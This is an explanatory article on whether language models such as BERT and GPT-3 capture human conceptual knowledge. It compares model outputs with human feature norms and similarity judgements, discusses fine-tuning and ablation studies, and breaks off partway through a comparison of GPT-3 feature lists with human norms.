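# Do large language models encode human conceptual knowledge? Evidence from feature lists and similarity judgements

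## Concepts, feature lists, similarity judgements and language models

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text to predict words and can then write text of its own. If someone asks it about dogs, it will usually say much what a person would, such as that dogs have fur, bark and live with people as pets. Psychologists have spent about half a century developing ways to study what people know about dogs, hammers and other everyday things, largely by asking them to list features and judge how alike things are. Since about 2021, researchers have asked language models the same questions and compared the answers with people's. The comparison bears on an old question in cognitive science, which is how much of their knowledge of the world people could in principle pick up from language alone. It also bears on the newer question of whether a program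 that talks sensibly about dogs has anything like a person's concept of a dog.

Most of these experiments used BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), GPT-4 or smaller models that anyone can download. Nearly all of these are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to newer models.

### What psychologists mean by a concept

In psychology, a concept is the mental representation a person uses to sort, recognise and reason about a kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise a breed they have never met and expect it to eat, bark and have puppies. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) brought together 52 researchers to agree on the field's vocabulary. They defined concepts as relatively stable units of knowledge in long-term memory that capture what a set of things have in common and spare a person from learning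 about every new instance separately. In the group's vote, 98% endorsed this wording, but the field is less settled than that. The paper also repeats a 1976 complaint by the psychologists George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird that concepts "have a nasty way of being whatever a theorist needs them to be".

In the oldest theory, a concept is a definition. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. This theory fails for most concepts because they have no exact definition (Wittgenstein's example was "game"). Prototype theory replaces the definition with a list of features, each weighted by how often it has occurred with the concept. According to exemplar theory, people use no such list and decide whether something is a dog by comparing it with the dogs they remember.

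Typicality is one reason researchers came to doubt that concepts are definitions. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, although both meet any definition of a bird equally well. Prototype theory easily explains this, since the robin has more of the heavily weighted bird features. Researchers measure typicality by asking people for ratings, and *THINGSplus*, a collection of data about everyday objects, contains such ratings for the members of 53 categories.

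A semantic feature is a short statement true of a concept, such as "has fur" or "is used for cutting". Features appeal to researchers partly because people can list them without training, and the overlap between two lists gives a measure of how similar the concepts are. Researchers can also derive categories from features that tend to occur together, as things with feathers mostly have wings and lay eggs. But one member of the glossary group, the neuroscientist Marina Bedny, dissented from the agreed definition of a concept partly because she thought it leaned too far towards features. She pointed out that even young children know that dogs, unlike chairs and rocks, come from others of their kind, and that they know this as part of a rough theory of how living things work. A feature list can include "eats" and "grows", but it doesn't explain why the two go together. Every experiment built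 on feature lists has this limitation, whether it tests people or models.

### How researchers collect features

A feature norm is a dataset of the features that many people listed for a large set of concepts, with a count of how many people gave each feature. The best-known set in English, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 concrete nouns. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) describes how the data were collected. Roughly 725 participants received booklets of 20 to 24 nouns, with ten blank lines for each noun, and wrote down as many features as they could. About 30 people saw each noun, and the norms include only features that at least five of them listed for it.

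Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) moved the task online and extended it to 638 concepts in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*. Their 123 participants, all native speakers of British English, typed at least five features for each concept, choosing a linking word such as "is", "has" or "does" from a menu. As before, 30 people saw each concept, but the published norms include any feature that two or more people gave.

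Researchers have to clean up raw answers before counting them. Devereux and colleagues removed words like "really" and "very", and split "has a long neck" into "has a long neck" and "has a neck". They merged "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" into one feature, because different people had used the different phrases, which suggested that all three expressed the same idea. They did part of this work with software and the rest by hand. The number of features a concept ends up with depends on these judgement calls. Antal and de Almeida object that splitting creates redundant features, and that the list of linking words produces phrases nobody would say, such as "does make choice" for the concept "menu".

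Feature lists record what comes to mind and seems worth mentioning, so a missing feature may be false or merely too obvious to write down. Before the final merging, 23 of the 30 people had written that a turtle has a shell and 18 that it swims. Only four had written that it has a tail and two that it has a head, though presumably all 30 knew that turtles have heads. McRae's cut-off of five people would exclude both features.

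Feature verification avoids this problem by asking whether a given concept has a given feature. The Leuven norms, which Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2008, combine the two tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,003 Dutch-speaking participants first listed ten features each for a handful of words, from a set of 295 animals and artefacts. Four raters then judged whether each feature in the pooled list was true of each concept, making hundreds of thousands of judgements. An empty cell in the resulting table means that all four raters said no, which is much stronger evidence than nobody having thought of the feature. However, the table treats four people's opinions as representative of everyone's.

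### From features to similarity: robin, penguin and hammer

Take three things and five yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | has wings | flies | has a beak | has a handle | is made of metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in five-dimensional space. The usual measure of similarity between two rows is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Robin and penguin share two features, so the sum is 2. Their lengths are √3 and √2, so the cosine is 2/√6, or 0.82. Hammer shares no features with robin or penguin, so its cosine with each is 0. Robin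 and penguin are therefore the closest pair, and hammer is the odd one out.

Real norms have thousands of columns and usually record how many people listed each feature instead of ones and zeros, but the arithmetic is the same. The cosine depends on which features are included. Adding a sixth feature, "swims", that is true only of the penguin lowers the cosine of robin and penguin from 0.82 to 0.67. Reilly and colleagues make the same point about semantic distance in general, with the example that a knife and a gun are far apart as kitchen implements but close together as weapons.

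### Asking for similarity directly

Researchers can also ask people directly how similar things are, without using features. In a pairwise rating task, a participant sees the names of two things and rates their similarity, typically from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly as items are added. The 30 tools and reptiles that Suresh and colleagues used make 435 pairs, and each of their ten raters rated every pair. A set of 1,854 objects makes about 1.7 million pairs.

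A triplet judgement is a choice among three things, so participants don't have to interpret a rating scale. They either pick the odd one out or say which of two things is more like a third. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, treat these as two framings of one task and report that they yield comparable structures. How two things are grouped depends heavily on the third. A robin and a penguin belong together when the third item is a hammer. If the third item is instead a sparrow, whose row in the table would match the robin's exactly, the penguin becomes the odd one out. For this reason, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together across many third objects.

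The largest collection of similarity judgements is part of THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday object concepts with photographs. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices online from 12,340 people. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices covered less than half of one per cent of them. To estimate the rest, the researchers fitted an embedding to the choices. An embedding gives each object a list of numbers that places it as a point in a space, and here objects that people tended to keep together lie close to each other.

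People do not always agree on these choices, which limits how well any model can predict them. Hebart and colleagues estimated that even an ideal model of the pooled data would predict only about 68% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of the shortfall is due to differences between people. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the answers were consistent about 86% of the time, though the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and memory may have helped. A model that predicts 60% of human choices is therefore only about 8 percentage points below the estimated ceiling.

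The participants in THINGS also looked at photographs, whereas most language models in these studies received only the objects' names. Photographs can change people's responses. Antal and de Almeida describe an earlier norming study in which a photograph of a toy basket overflowing with toys led people to list "has toys" and "is full of toys", which describe that photograph more than baskets in general. If people group two THINGS objects because both happen to be red in the pictures, a model given only the names lacks the information to reproduce that grouping. Some of the mismatch between models and THINGS data must therefore come from the photographs rather than from differences in concepts, though it is hard to say how much.

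### Comparing one similarity structure with another

A similarity structure is the whole pattern of similarities among a set of concepts. The simplest way to compare a model's structure with people's is to list every pair of concepts, record the human similarity and the model's similarity for each pair, and correlate the two sets of numbers. The correlation is 1 if the model's similarities rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers often call this method representational similarity analysis. It works even when the two sets of numbers come from quite different sources, such as feature lists and ratings.

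Devereux and colleagues did this for two sets of human data, using the 415 concepts that appear in both the CSLB and the McRae norms. They left out category labels such as "is a bird" and computed the cosine between every pair of concepts in each set. The two sets of cosines had a rank correlation of 0.62, so the structures agreed well but far from perfectly, even though both groups of people did nearly the same task on the same words. Differences in the menu, the merging rules and the country probably account for some of the gap. A correlation of 0.6 between a model and people would be about as high as this correlation between two groups of people.

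Procrustes R² compares embeddings, which are sets of points, instead of columns of similarities. Imagine two maps of the same towns, drawn at different scales, one of them upside down. Slide, turn and resize one map until its towns lie as close as possible to the same towns on the other, then measure the distances that remain. As Studdiford and colleagues define it,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared leftover distances) / (sum of squares in the human embedding).

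The denominator is the total spread of the human points. An R² of 1 means that the two maps coincide after the adjustment, and an R² of 0.7 means that the model's map accounts for 70% of the spread in the human map.

The correlation and Procrustes R² are easy to confuse. A correlation must be squared to give a share of variation, so the 0.62 between the two norms corresponds to about 39%. Even then, it describes pairs of concepts, whereas Procrustes R² describes their positions. Both measures can also be high when a model captures only broad categories. For example, if half the concepts are birds and half are tools, a model that only separates birds from tools can score well on either measure without representing a robin as more like a sparrow than a penguin.

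### How a language model comes to have anything to compare

Language models learn by predicting words. The model receives a stretch of text with a word missing, either the next word (as in the GPT models) or one blanked out in the middle (as in BERT), and assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the right word more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. "Robin" and "sparrow" appear in similar contexts, near words like "nest", "sang" and "garden", so a model predicts better if it treats them alike. It therefore learns similarities of meaning as a by-product of predicting words, without anyone programming in the fact that robins are birds.

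Older methods used the same regularity more directly. GloVe, for example, starts from a table of how often words occur near each other and fits one vector to each word so that the vectors reproduce the pattern in the table. These word vectors are static, so "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of cricket equipment. The cosine between two such vectors predicts people's similarity ratings fairly well, but it cannot express how two things are related. Bhatia and Richie, in *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge*, give the example of "cat" and "fur". Static vectors capture that the two go together, but cosine alone cannot distinguish "cats have fur" from "fur has cats".

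Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every word in the text and recomputes it using information from the other words, so that by the upper layers "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Word order also affects the result, so the network can treat "cats have fur" and "fur has cats" differently. The drawback for psychologists is that they can no longer look up a single vector for "bat", because it has a different one in each layer and each sentence.

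Researchers have three ways to test such a model, and much of the disagreement among their results comes from their choice of method. The first is to read the model's vectors and compute cosines, as with static vectors, but researchers must then choose which layer and which sentence to use. Studdiford and colleagues avoided this method because there is no general way to find the parts of a model that encode its semantic knowledge, let alone one that works across model families.

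Researchers can prompt a language model with the same question they would give a human participant and record its reply. Suresh and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3 a prompt worded much like "List the features of a [thing]." This lets researchers compare people and models on the same test, but the model's reply may also reflect the wording of the question and any examples included with it. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) showed the model three sample answers from the McRae norms before each new question. They acknowledged that GPT-3 might have been imitating how people list features instead of revealing the knowledge it had available.

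Researchers can also fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of data. Bhatia and Richie fine-tuned BERT on sentences built from human feature norms, then tested it on concepts and features that were not in those sentences. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model could not otherwise express, but it also adds human answers to the model, so researchers must test carefully to separate knowledge the model already had from what they added.

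### Three claims a match could support

If a model's answers about robins, penguins and hammers look like people's, one can draw a stronger or a weaker conclusion from that. Writers on the subject do not always make clear which one they are drawing.

The predictive claim is that a model's outputs or vectors predict human answers. It is the easiest claim to test, by checking predictions against human data that was not used to build the model. It is also modest, since static word vectors satisfy it to a fair degree and it would hold even if the model reached its answers in a completely different way from people.

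The representational claim is that the model has a stable internal organisation of concepts, similar to people's, and that this organisation drives its answers. Matching human answers well on one task is not enough to show this. A model might list wings and a beak for both the robin and the penguin, but then pick the penguin as the odd one out from robin, penguin and hammer. Its lists may predict human lists very well, but the two answers do not seem to come from one organisation of concepts. Evidence for the claim has to come from agreement across tasks or from inside the model, ideally by altering a suspected representation and checking whether the answers change with it.

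The knowledge claim is that the model has concepts and uses them to know things. Whether this is true depends partly on the philosophical question of what a concept requires. Some people hold that a concept must be grounded, meaning that it is connected to perception, action or the things it is about, and not only to other words. Others would require something closer to Bedny's rough theory of living things, which would let the model work out what follows if a penguin's egg hatches under a duck. Someone who holds either view can accept every correlation between models and people and still deny that the model knows what a penguin is.

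## A fine-tuned BERT that judges which features things have

Bhatia and Richie wanted a model that could predict what people know about almost any everyday concept. In a *Psychological Review* paper (online 2021, print 2024), they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether statements about features are true, such as "cat has fur" (true) and "tractor has fur" (false). The model did well on concepts and features absent from the fine-tuning data, and it reproduced many findings from older experiments on people. But it was fine-tuned on human answers from feature norms, so its success could come from what BERT had already learned from text, what it learned from the norms, or both.

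### Predicting features from word vectors

Researchers had already tried to predict features from static word vectors. In *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, Făgărăşan, Vecchi and Clark (2015) used partial least squares regression to learn a mapping from word vectors to feature counts for the concepts in the McRae norms. Each concept had 2,526 feature counts, nearly all of them zero. The method reduces the vectors and the counts to a small number of shared dimensions (50 here), chosen so that the two vary together as closely as possible, and uses these dimensions to predict the counts from the vectors.

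The researchers fitted the mapping on 400 concepts and tested it on 138 others. For "sparrow", the top predictions were that it is a bird, flies, and has feathers, a beak and wings, all of which people had listed. For "jar", the top predictions were that it is made of plastic or metal, is round and is found in kitchens, and the predicted features resembled those of a bucket or a strainer more than those of a jar. The researchers suspected that the norms had too few distinguishing features for the mapping to learn that a jar usually has a lid and a bucket doesn't. The mapping failed completely outside concrete nouns, and its top predictions for "love" were that it is an animal, is made of metal and is sharp.

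*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) reversed the direction of the mapping. The researchers kept the GloVe word vectors fixed and gave each feature a random starting point in the same space. Training then pulled "has fur" towards "cat" and pushed randomly drawn features away from it. The model's predictions for a new word were the features closest to it. If people had listed 15 features for a concept, the researchers took the 15 closest and counted how many were on the human list. The average overlap for new concepts was 35% on the McRae norms and 44% on the CSLB norms, against 33% and 41% for the best partial least squares model. For concepts used in training, the overlap was about 90%, so most of what Feature2Vec learned about those words did not carry over to others.

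Neither method can say anything about a feature that is missing from its training norms, because it has no column or point for it.

### Turning norms into sentences

Bhatia and Richie got round this by writing concepts and features out as sentences, which BERT can process even when the concept or feature is new to it. They used the McRae norms, the CSLB norms and a set of category norms, in which people had named members of 70 categories such as "a four-footed animal". They joined concepts to their listed features to make true sentences. From CSLB they took all 26,075 features as participants had typed them, so "cat has fur" and "cat is fluffy" stayed separate.

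They included each true sentence once for every person who had given that answer. Thirteen CSLB participants wrote that a cat has fur, so that sentence appears 13 times. They also added tautologies such as "cat is a cat". The total was 245,642 true sentences, of which 58,385 were unique.

They then made the same number of false sentences in two ways. They made 212,055 by replacing the concept with a random one for which nobody had listed the feature, so "cat has fur" became "tractor has fur". They made the other 33,587 by swapping subject and object, so "cat hunts mouse" became "mouse hunts cat" and "cat has fur" became "fur has cat". The swaps were meant to teach the model that the direction of a relation matters.

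The version of BERT they used has 12 layers and 110 million weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Google had pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. BERT condenses a sentence into one vector, and Bhatia and Richie added an output layer that turns this vector into two activations, T for true and F for false. The probability that the sentence is true is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(F − T)).

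If the activations T and F are equal, P is 0.5. If T is larger by 2, P is 0.88, and if it is larger by 5, P is 0.993. Beyond that P hardly changes, so the difference T − F is more useful than the probability for tests where degrees matter. Fine-tuning adjusted all 110 million weights, not only the output layer, and this matters when asking what the norms contributed.

### Accuracy on new sentences, concepts and domains

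Bhatia and Richie repeatedly trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Kept out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentences | 93% |
| Concepts | 86% |
| Features | 87% |
| Concepts and features together | 88% |
| Whole domains | 78% |

The first row is the easiest test, because the model may have seen "cat has fur" and "dog has claws" before it has to judge "cat has claws". For the last row, the model was fine-tuned without any sentences from the feature norms about certain categories, such as birds, drinks or kitchenware, and then judged sentences about them. Most of the drop in the harder tests came from the model calling true sentences false.

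Half of the training sentences were true, but most random pairings of a concept and a feature are false, so the model might have learned to label too many sentences true. To check, Bhatia and Richie paired each of 560 concepts with each of 4,654 features, making about 2.6 million sentences. The model labelled 5.26% of them true. This rules out a large bias towards labelling sentences true, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the sentences are true. The model attributed about 245 features to each concept on average, far more than people list for any concept, though people leave out much of what they know.

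The same gap in the norms affects the accuracy figures. Sentences were labelled false if nobody had listed the feature, and these included "axe is made of metal", "rabbit is a mammal" and "woodpecker has a beak". The model classified all three as true, which counted as errors. Bhatia and Richie asked 19 people to judge 100 sentences labelled false, 50 that the model rated most likely to be true and 50 that it rated least likely. On average, 78% of people called the first group true, compared with 10% for the second. The model's real accuracy is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, though a check of the most extreme cases can't show by how much. Other errors came from unusual meanings. The model confidently rejected "corn is a snake" and "beta is a fish", and many people might reject them too.

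BERT had no clear advantage over the older method, Feature2Vec, on that method's own test. Using the same training and test concepts as Derby and colleagues, it recovered 37% of the listed features on the McRae norms and 43% on CSLB, against 35% and 44% for Feature2Vec. BERT does add coverage, because it can judge features that nobody listed in the norms.

### What each comparison model leaves out

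Bhatia and Richie compared the full model with six others, each lacking some part of it. The table lists the models roughly from best to worst in overall accuracy.

| Comparison model | What it lacks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | The exchanged sentences | Same as the full model |
| No pretraining | Everything BERT learned from text except its input word vectors | Same fine-tuning, with the other weights starting at random |
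| Last layer | Fine-tuning of BERT itself | A weighted sum of the numbers in BERT's final sentence vector |
| Sentence probability | Fine-tuning of BERT itself | How probable BERT finds the sentence as a piece of text |
| GloVe | BERT | Cosine between the concept and the average of the feature's words |
| First layer | Fine-tuning and all of BERT's processing | A weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged input word vectors |

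The full model beat all six on every split of the data. The second and third rows are the most informative to compare, because one model lacks most of the pretraining and the other most of the fine-tuning. The model without pretraining did better than the last-layer model on new sentences about familiar concepts, but it did poorly on new concepts and features, and no better than GloVe on new domains. Fine-tuning on norms was therefore enough for familiar concepts, but generalising further required what BERT had learned from text. The last-layer model could handle some new concepts and domains, but often had trouble separating true sentences from false ones.

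GloVe, whose cosines ignore word order, scored 44% on the exchanged sentences, which is worse than guessing. The full model did better on exchanged sentences than on those with a replaced concept, but the version that never saw exchanged sentences in training lost this advantage, even though it had the same pretraining. BERT can represent word order, but it needed examples before it used word order for this task. Some of the exchanged sentences may also have been easy to reject from their first word alone. "Fur" rarely starts a true sentence in the training data, so the model could learn to reject "fur has cat" without learning anything about cats.

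### Tests on older experiments

Bhatia and Richie also tested the model on the materials of 25 published experiments, because high accuracy on norms is not very surprising after training on norms. Together, these experiments had established 17 effects in how people answer questions about concepts. Only 7.67% of the test sentences were in the training data.

Several of the effects concern how quickly people answer. BERT has no equivalent of response time, so Bhatia and Richie treated a larger difference between T and F as a faster answer. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian found that people confirm "canary is a bird" faster than "canary is an animal", and they explained this by a mental hierarchy in which "animal" is one step further from "canary" than "bird" is. The model showed the same pattern, with T − F falling by about 2.9 for each step. Later experiments found exceptions. For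 example, people confirm "bear is an animal" faster than "bear is a mammal", apparently because they associate bears more closely with "animal" than with "mammal". In the model, T − F was clearly larger for the nearer category with birds, but this difference disappeared with mammals. GloVe reproduced this exception too, so a measure of how related two words are is enough to produce it.

Relatedness makes people quicker to accept true sentences but slower to reject false ones. For example, they take longer to reject "all buildings are houses" than "all buildings are roses". These opposite effects make a better test, and only the full model and the version without exchanged sentences reproduced both.

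Bhatia and Richie could correlate the model's activations directly with human data on typicality and similarity. The model had no direct way to rate similarity, so they measured the similarity of robins and sparrows, for example, by averaging its activations for "robin is a sparrow" and "sparrow is a robin".

| Human data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Typicality ratings in 10 categories | 0.32 |
| Typicality ratings in 18 categories, with some non-members | 0.58 |
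| Similarity of 999 word pairs, as distinct from association | 0.51 |
| Similarity of things in the same category | 0.58 |
| Difference in rated similarity when the order of two words changes | 0.26 |

The two typicality results differ partly because the second set includes items that are hardly members of their category, such as bees and chicken eggs under "birds". Rating these below a robin is easier than ranking a robin against a penguin. Within the first set, the correlation ranged from 0.10 for sports to 0.70 for clothing. Plain cosines cannot capture the last row at all, because people find "age" a good synonym for "era" but not the reverse, and a cosine is the same in both directions.

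The model also reproduced a finding by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis that typical members of a category share more features with the other members. Bhatia and Richie took the features that the model assigned to 560 concepts and measured how much each concept's features overlapped with those of the rest of its category. This overlap had a correlation of 0.45 with human typicality ratings, while overlap with other categories had a correlation of −0.16. This is more interesting than a direct typicality judgement because it links the features that the model assigns to the typicality that people report.

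The model's clearest failure was with opposites. People reject "boys are girls" faster than "boys are sisters", but the model firmly rejected the second and sometimes accepted the first. It also tended to reject true sentences about loosely related things, such as "sharks have skin". Bhatia and Richie attributed both errors to the model relying too much on relatedness. Other effects were in the right direction but too weak to count, including the finding that a pie is a more typical dessert than pastry.

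The fine-tuned BERT accepted that sharks are animals and that animals have skin, yet could not reliably conclude that sharks have skin. People can be inconsistent too. Many agree that a husky is a dog and that a dog is a pet, but deny that a husky is a pet, and the model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with how often people were inconsistent in this way. But people have little trouble judging that sharks have skin, either because they know what sharks look like or because they can infer it. Bhatia and Richie suggested adding a separate reasoning step that would look up the two simpler facts and combine them.

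They also suggested that the successes may have come about because the classic experiments measured fast, shallow judgements that depend on the same associations found in text. If so, a model can match these results without much of what people use when they stop and think.

### Did the norms teach BERT concepts or only the task?

Bhatia and Richie propose that pretraining gave BERT knowledge of the world and of language, and that fine-tuning taught it to use this knowledge to judge sentences. The best evidence for this is that the full model did much better than GloVe on new domains, while the model without pretraining did not. Both were trained on the same norms, so the full model's success on new domains can't have come from the norms alone.

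But the norms may well also have supplied much of the human-like structure. The model without pretraining reproduced several of the response-time effects, including Collins and Quillian's, and it predicted the first set of typicality ratings better than the full model did. The training data may even have contained information about typicality. In the category norms, 97% of people named "cat" as a four-footed animal and 23% named "mouse", so the training set repeated "cat is a four-footed animal" ten times and the mouse sentence twice. People tend to name typical members of a category more readily, so a model trained on these repetitions could learn typicality from human answers, whether or not it had learned any from text. The raw vectors of models like BERT generally show only weak typicality.

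Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Prediction is not Explanation*. They tested the assumption that if features can be predicted from a model's vectors, the vectors must contain them. They mapped BERT's input word vectors to the McRae norms with partial least squares and scored the top ten predictions for each concept on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding listed features and avoiding others. The score was 0.25. It was still 0.10 when they gave each concept random features instead, and 0.23 when they replaced only the category features, so that a raven might be a fruit or a building. Even when they used the McRae features themselves as input, so that the method already had the information it was supposed to predict, it scored only 0.27. One reason is that 67% of the McRae features each belong to only one concept, so the method cannot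 learn them when that concept is held out.

The problem was different with dense ratings. In one set, people had rated 534 words on dimensions such as taste and brightness, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension, the correlation was still 0.71. This difference is not part of a word's meaning, so a high correlation does not by itself show that BERT encodes what the ratings measure.

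The evidence for similarity did hold up under their controls. For the McRae norms, on average 37% of a concept's ten nearest neighbours by predicted features were also among its ten nearest by real features, compared with 19% for random features. So BERT's input vectors do contain information about which things are alike, but the usual scores can't show that they contain information about particular features.

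These results don't transfer directly to Bhatia and Richie's model, which reads whole sentences and whose weights changed in training. Their ablations also provide some of the controls that the simpler mappings lacked. But none of the six comparison models was trained on scrambled norms, in which a tractor might be listed as having fur. If BERT could learn scrambled norms almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy would be little evidence of prior knowledge. This seems unlikely for held-out concepts, because there would be no pattern to carry over, but it would be worth checking.

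The ablations also don't fully separate the effects of pretraining and human data. The "no pretraining" model kept BERT's pretrained word vectors, which already place similar words near each other, so its successes don't show what a model can learn from norms alone. The last-layer model used human labels to fit its weighted sum, and its input was only one vector. Its difficulty telling true from false could mean that the knowledge was absent or that it was elsewhere in the network.

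The ablations suggest that most of the model's ability to generalise to new domains came from pretraining, while fine-tuning on the norms set the boundary between true and false and made the model sensitive to the direction of a relation. Either pretraining or the norms might have been enough to explain typicality and several of the response-time effects. The study makes a strong case for the predictive claim, but the claim applies to BERT fine-tuned on half a million labelled sentences, not to BERT alone.

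The fine-tuned model offers much less support for the representational claim. Bhatia and Richie took its last-layer vectors for fragments such as "dog is" and "dog has". Similarities between the "is" vectors had a correlation of 0.15 with similarities based on the "is" features in the McRae norms, and the correlation for "has" was 0.11. Each set of vectors fit its own kind of feature slightly better than the other kind, so the model does adjust a concept to the relation. But these correlations are far below the 0.62 correlation between two sets of human norms. Fragments are unusual input for a model trained on full sentences, and another layer might have done better. Still, although the model judged 93% of new sentences correctly, Bhatia and Richie found little sign in the one layer they examined that it organises concepts as the norms do.

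Later work could test models without first training them on norms. GPT-3 wrote feature lists from a prompt with a few examples, and *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) used the true-or-false task to test a model Google had trained to follow written instructions.

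## Feature lists written by language models and checked by people

Bhatia and Richie's fine-tuned BERT could only judge features it was given, whereas GPT-3 can write a whole feature list with no further training. The lists it wrote for a 2022 study predicted human similarity judgements about as well as human norms did, though this doesn't show that every listed feature was true. Researchers later compared models' yes/no answers about features with people's and found many disagreements, some of which came from gaps or mistakes in the human data.

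### How GPT-3 listed features for 1,854 objects

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so Hansen and Hebart wrote their prompt as a series of questions and answers. They asked for the properties of an object such as a chair, let GPT-3 answer, and then replaced its answer with the features from the McRae norms (it is furniture, it is made of wood and so on). They stopped after three of these examples because the answers no longer seemed to improve and longer prompts cost more. They then asked the same question about each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, deleting each answer before asking the next question so that the prompt contained only the same three examples and the new question.

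The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times with different example concepts, partly to imitate human norms, which pool the answers of about 30 people. Each feature's count was the number of runs in which it appeared. But 30 runs of one model are less independent than 30 people, because an error built into GPT-3 can recur in every run, while many people rarely share the same odd idea about a concept.

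Software cleaned the answers by splitting them at commas and removing single words, tautologies and anything that didn't begin with a pronoun. As in the CSLB norms, it also removed qualifying words, split compound features and merged synonyms, but it found the synonyms with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. These rules are cruder than the partly manual cleaning behind the human norms. One of them cut off subordinate clauses, which would reduce "it is an animal that lays eggs" to "it is an animal", but this rule affected fewer than 2% of the features.

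In the last step, Hansen and Hebart removed rare features. GPT-3 had produced 63,467 different features, many of them for only one object. They plotted how many would remain at each cut-off for the number of runs, and chose a cut-off of four, where the curve bent. Less than a fifth of the different features remained. Removing the rest did not affect how well the lists did in the later tests.

### More features, of roughly the same kinds

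| Norms | Concepts | Different features | Features per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 2,524 | 13 |
| CSLB | 638 | 5,929 | 36 |
| GPT-3, before filtering | 1,854 | 63,467 | 102 |
| GPT-3, after filtering | 1,854 | 11,683 | 67 |

The gap between the two human sets comes mostly from the stricter cut-off in the McRae norms. When Devereux and colleagues applied that cut-off of five people to both sets, leaving out category labels, the averages for the shared concepts were 14 and 12. GPT-3's 67 features passed a cut-off of four, so it produced roughly five times as many as people do under a similar rule.

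Hansen and Hebart sorted random samples of features by hand into six types, including taxonomic ("is a bird"), visual, functional and encyclopedic. Encyclopedic features were common in both the human and GPT-3 lists, and perceptual ones were less common. GPT-3 gave more functional features than the CSLB participants, but it differed less from the McRae participants. Hansen and Hebart took this as a sign that the gap with CSLB reflects differences between groups of people or between cleaning methods, rather than something peculiar to GPT-3. However, the examples given to GPT-3 came from the McRae norms, so imitating them would have produced the same result.

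A model can also match people's overall mix while differing from them on individual concepts. For example, people might mostly describe how animals look and what tools are for, while the model does the reverse. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the mix word by word for 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave the models the instructions from an earlier study of people and asked for five properties of each word. Another language model then sorted the properties into four types: taxonomic, about the thing itself, about situations, or introspective. For each type, the researchers correlated its share of the model's answers with its share of people's answers across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

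On 119 concrete words the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, while the correlation between two halves of the human participants was 0.92. So even models much stronger than GPT-3 differ a good deal from people in the kinds of features they mention for each concept. They did even worse on abstract words, which Hansen and Hebart hadn't tested. The best score in two experiments was 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. In the experiment with 293 abstract nouns, the models gave more word associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and inner states.

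### Predicting similarity from GPT-3's lists

Hansen and Hebart treated each object's feature list as a vector of counts, computed the cosine between every pair of vectors, and correlated the cosines with three sets of human judgements.

| Human data | McRae | CSLB | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of 55 word pairs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Similarity of 26 word pairs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
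| Similarity of 317 THINGS objects | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The first two rows are weak evidence because they contain few pairs. A correlation of 0.62 on 26 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8, which is far wider than the differences between the columns. In the third row, which covers about 50,000 pairs, GPT-3's lists did about as well as CSLB and better than McRae. The McRae norms may have done worse because their strict cut-off leaves fewer features to compare.

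Two sets of lists can predict similarity equally well but capture different information. To check for this, Hansen and Hebart used variance partitioning, which splits the variation in human similarity into the parts that only one set explains and the part that both explain. The CSLB cosines explain 39.8% of the variation (0.63 squared, before rounding), and GPT-3's explain 38.7%. Together, the two sets explain 43.6%, whereas they would explain the sum, 78.5%, if they captured entirely separate information. The difference, about 35%, is the variation that both sets explain.

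| Comparison | Shared | Human lists only | GPT-3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSLB and GPT-3 | 34.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| McRae and GPT-3 | 30.0% | 1.3% | 8.6% |

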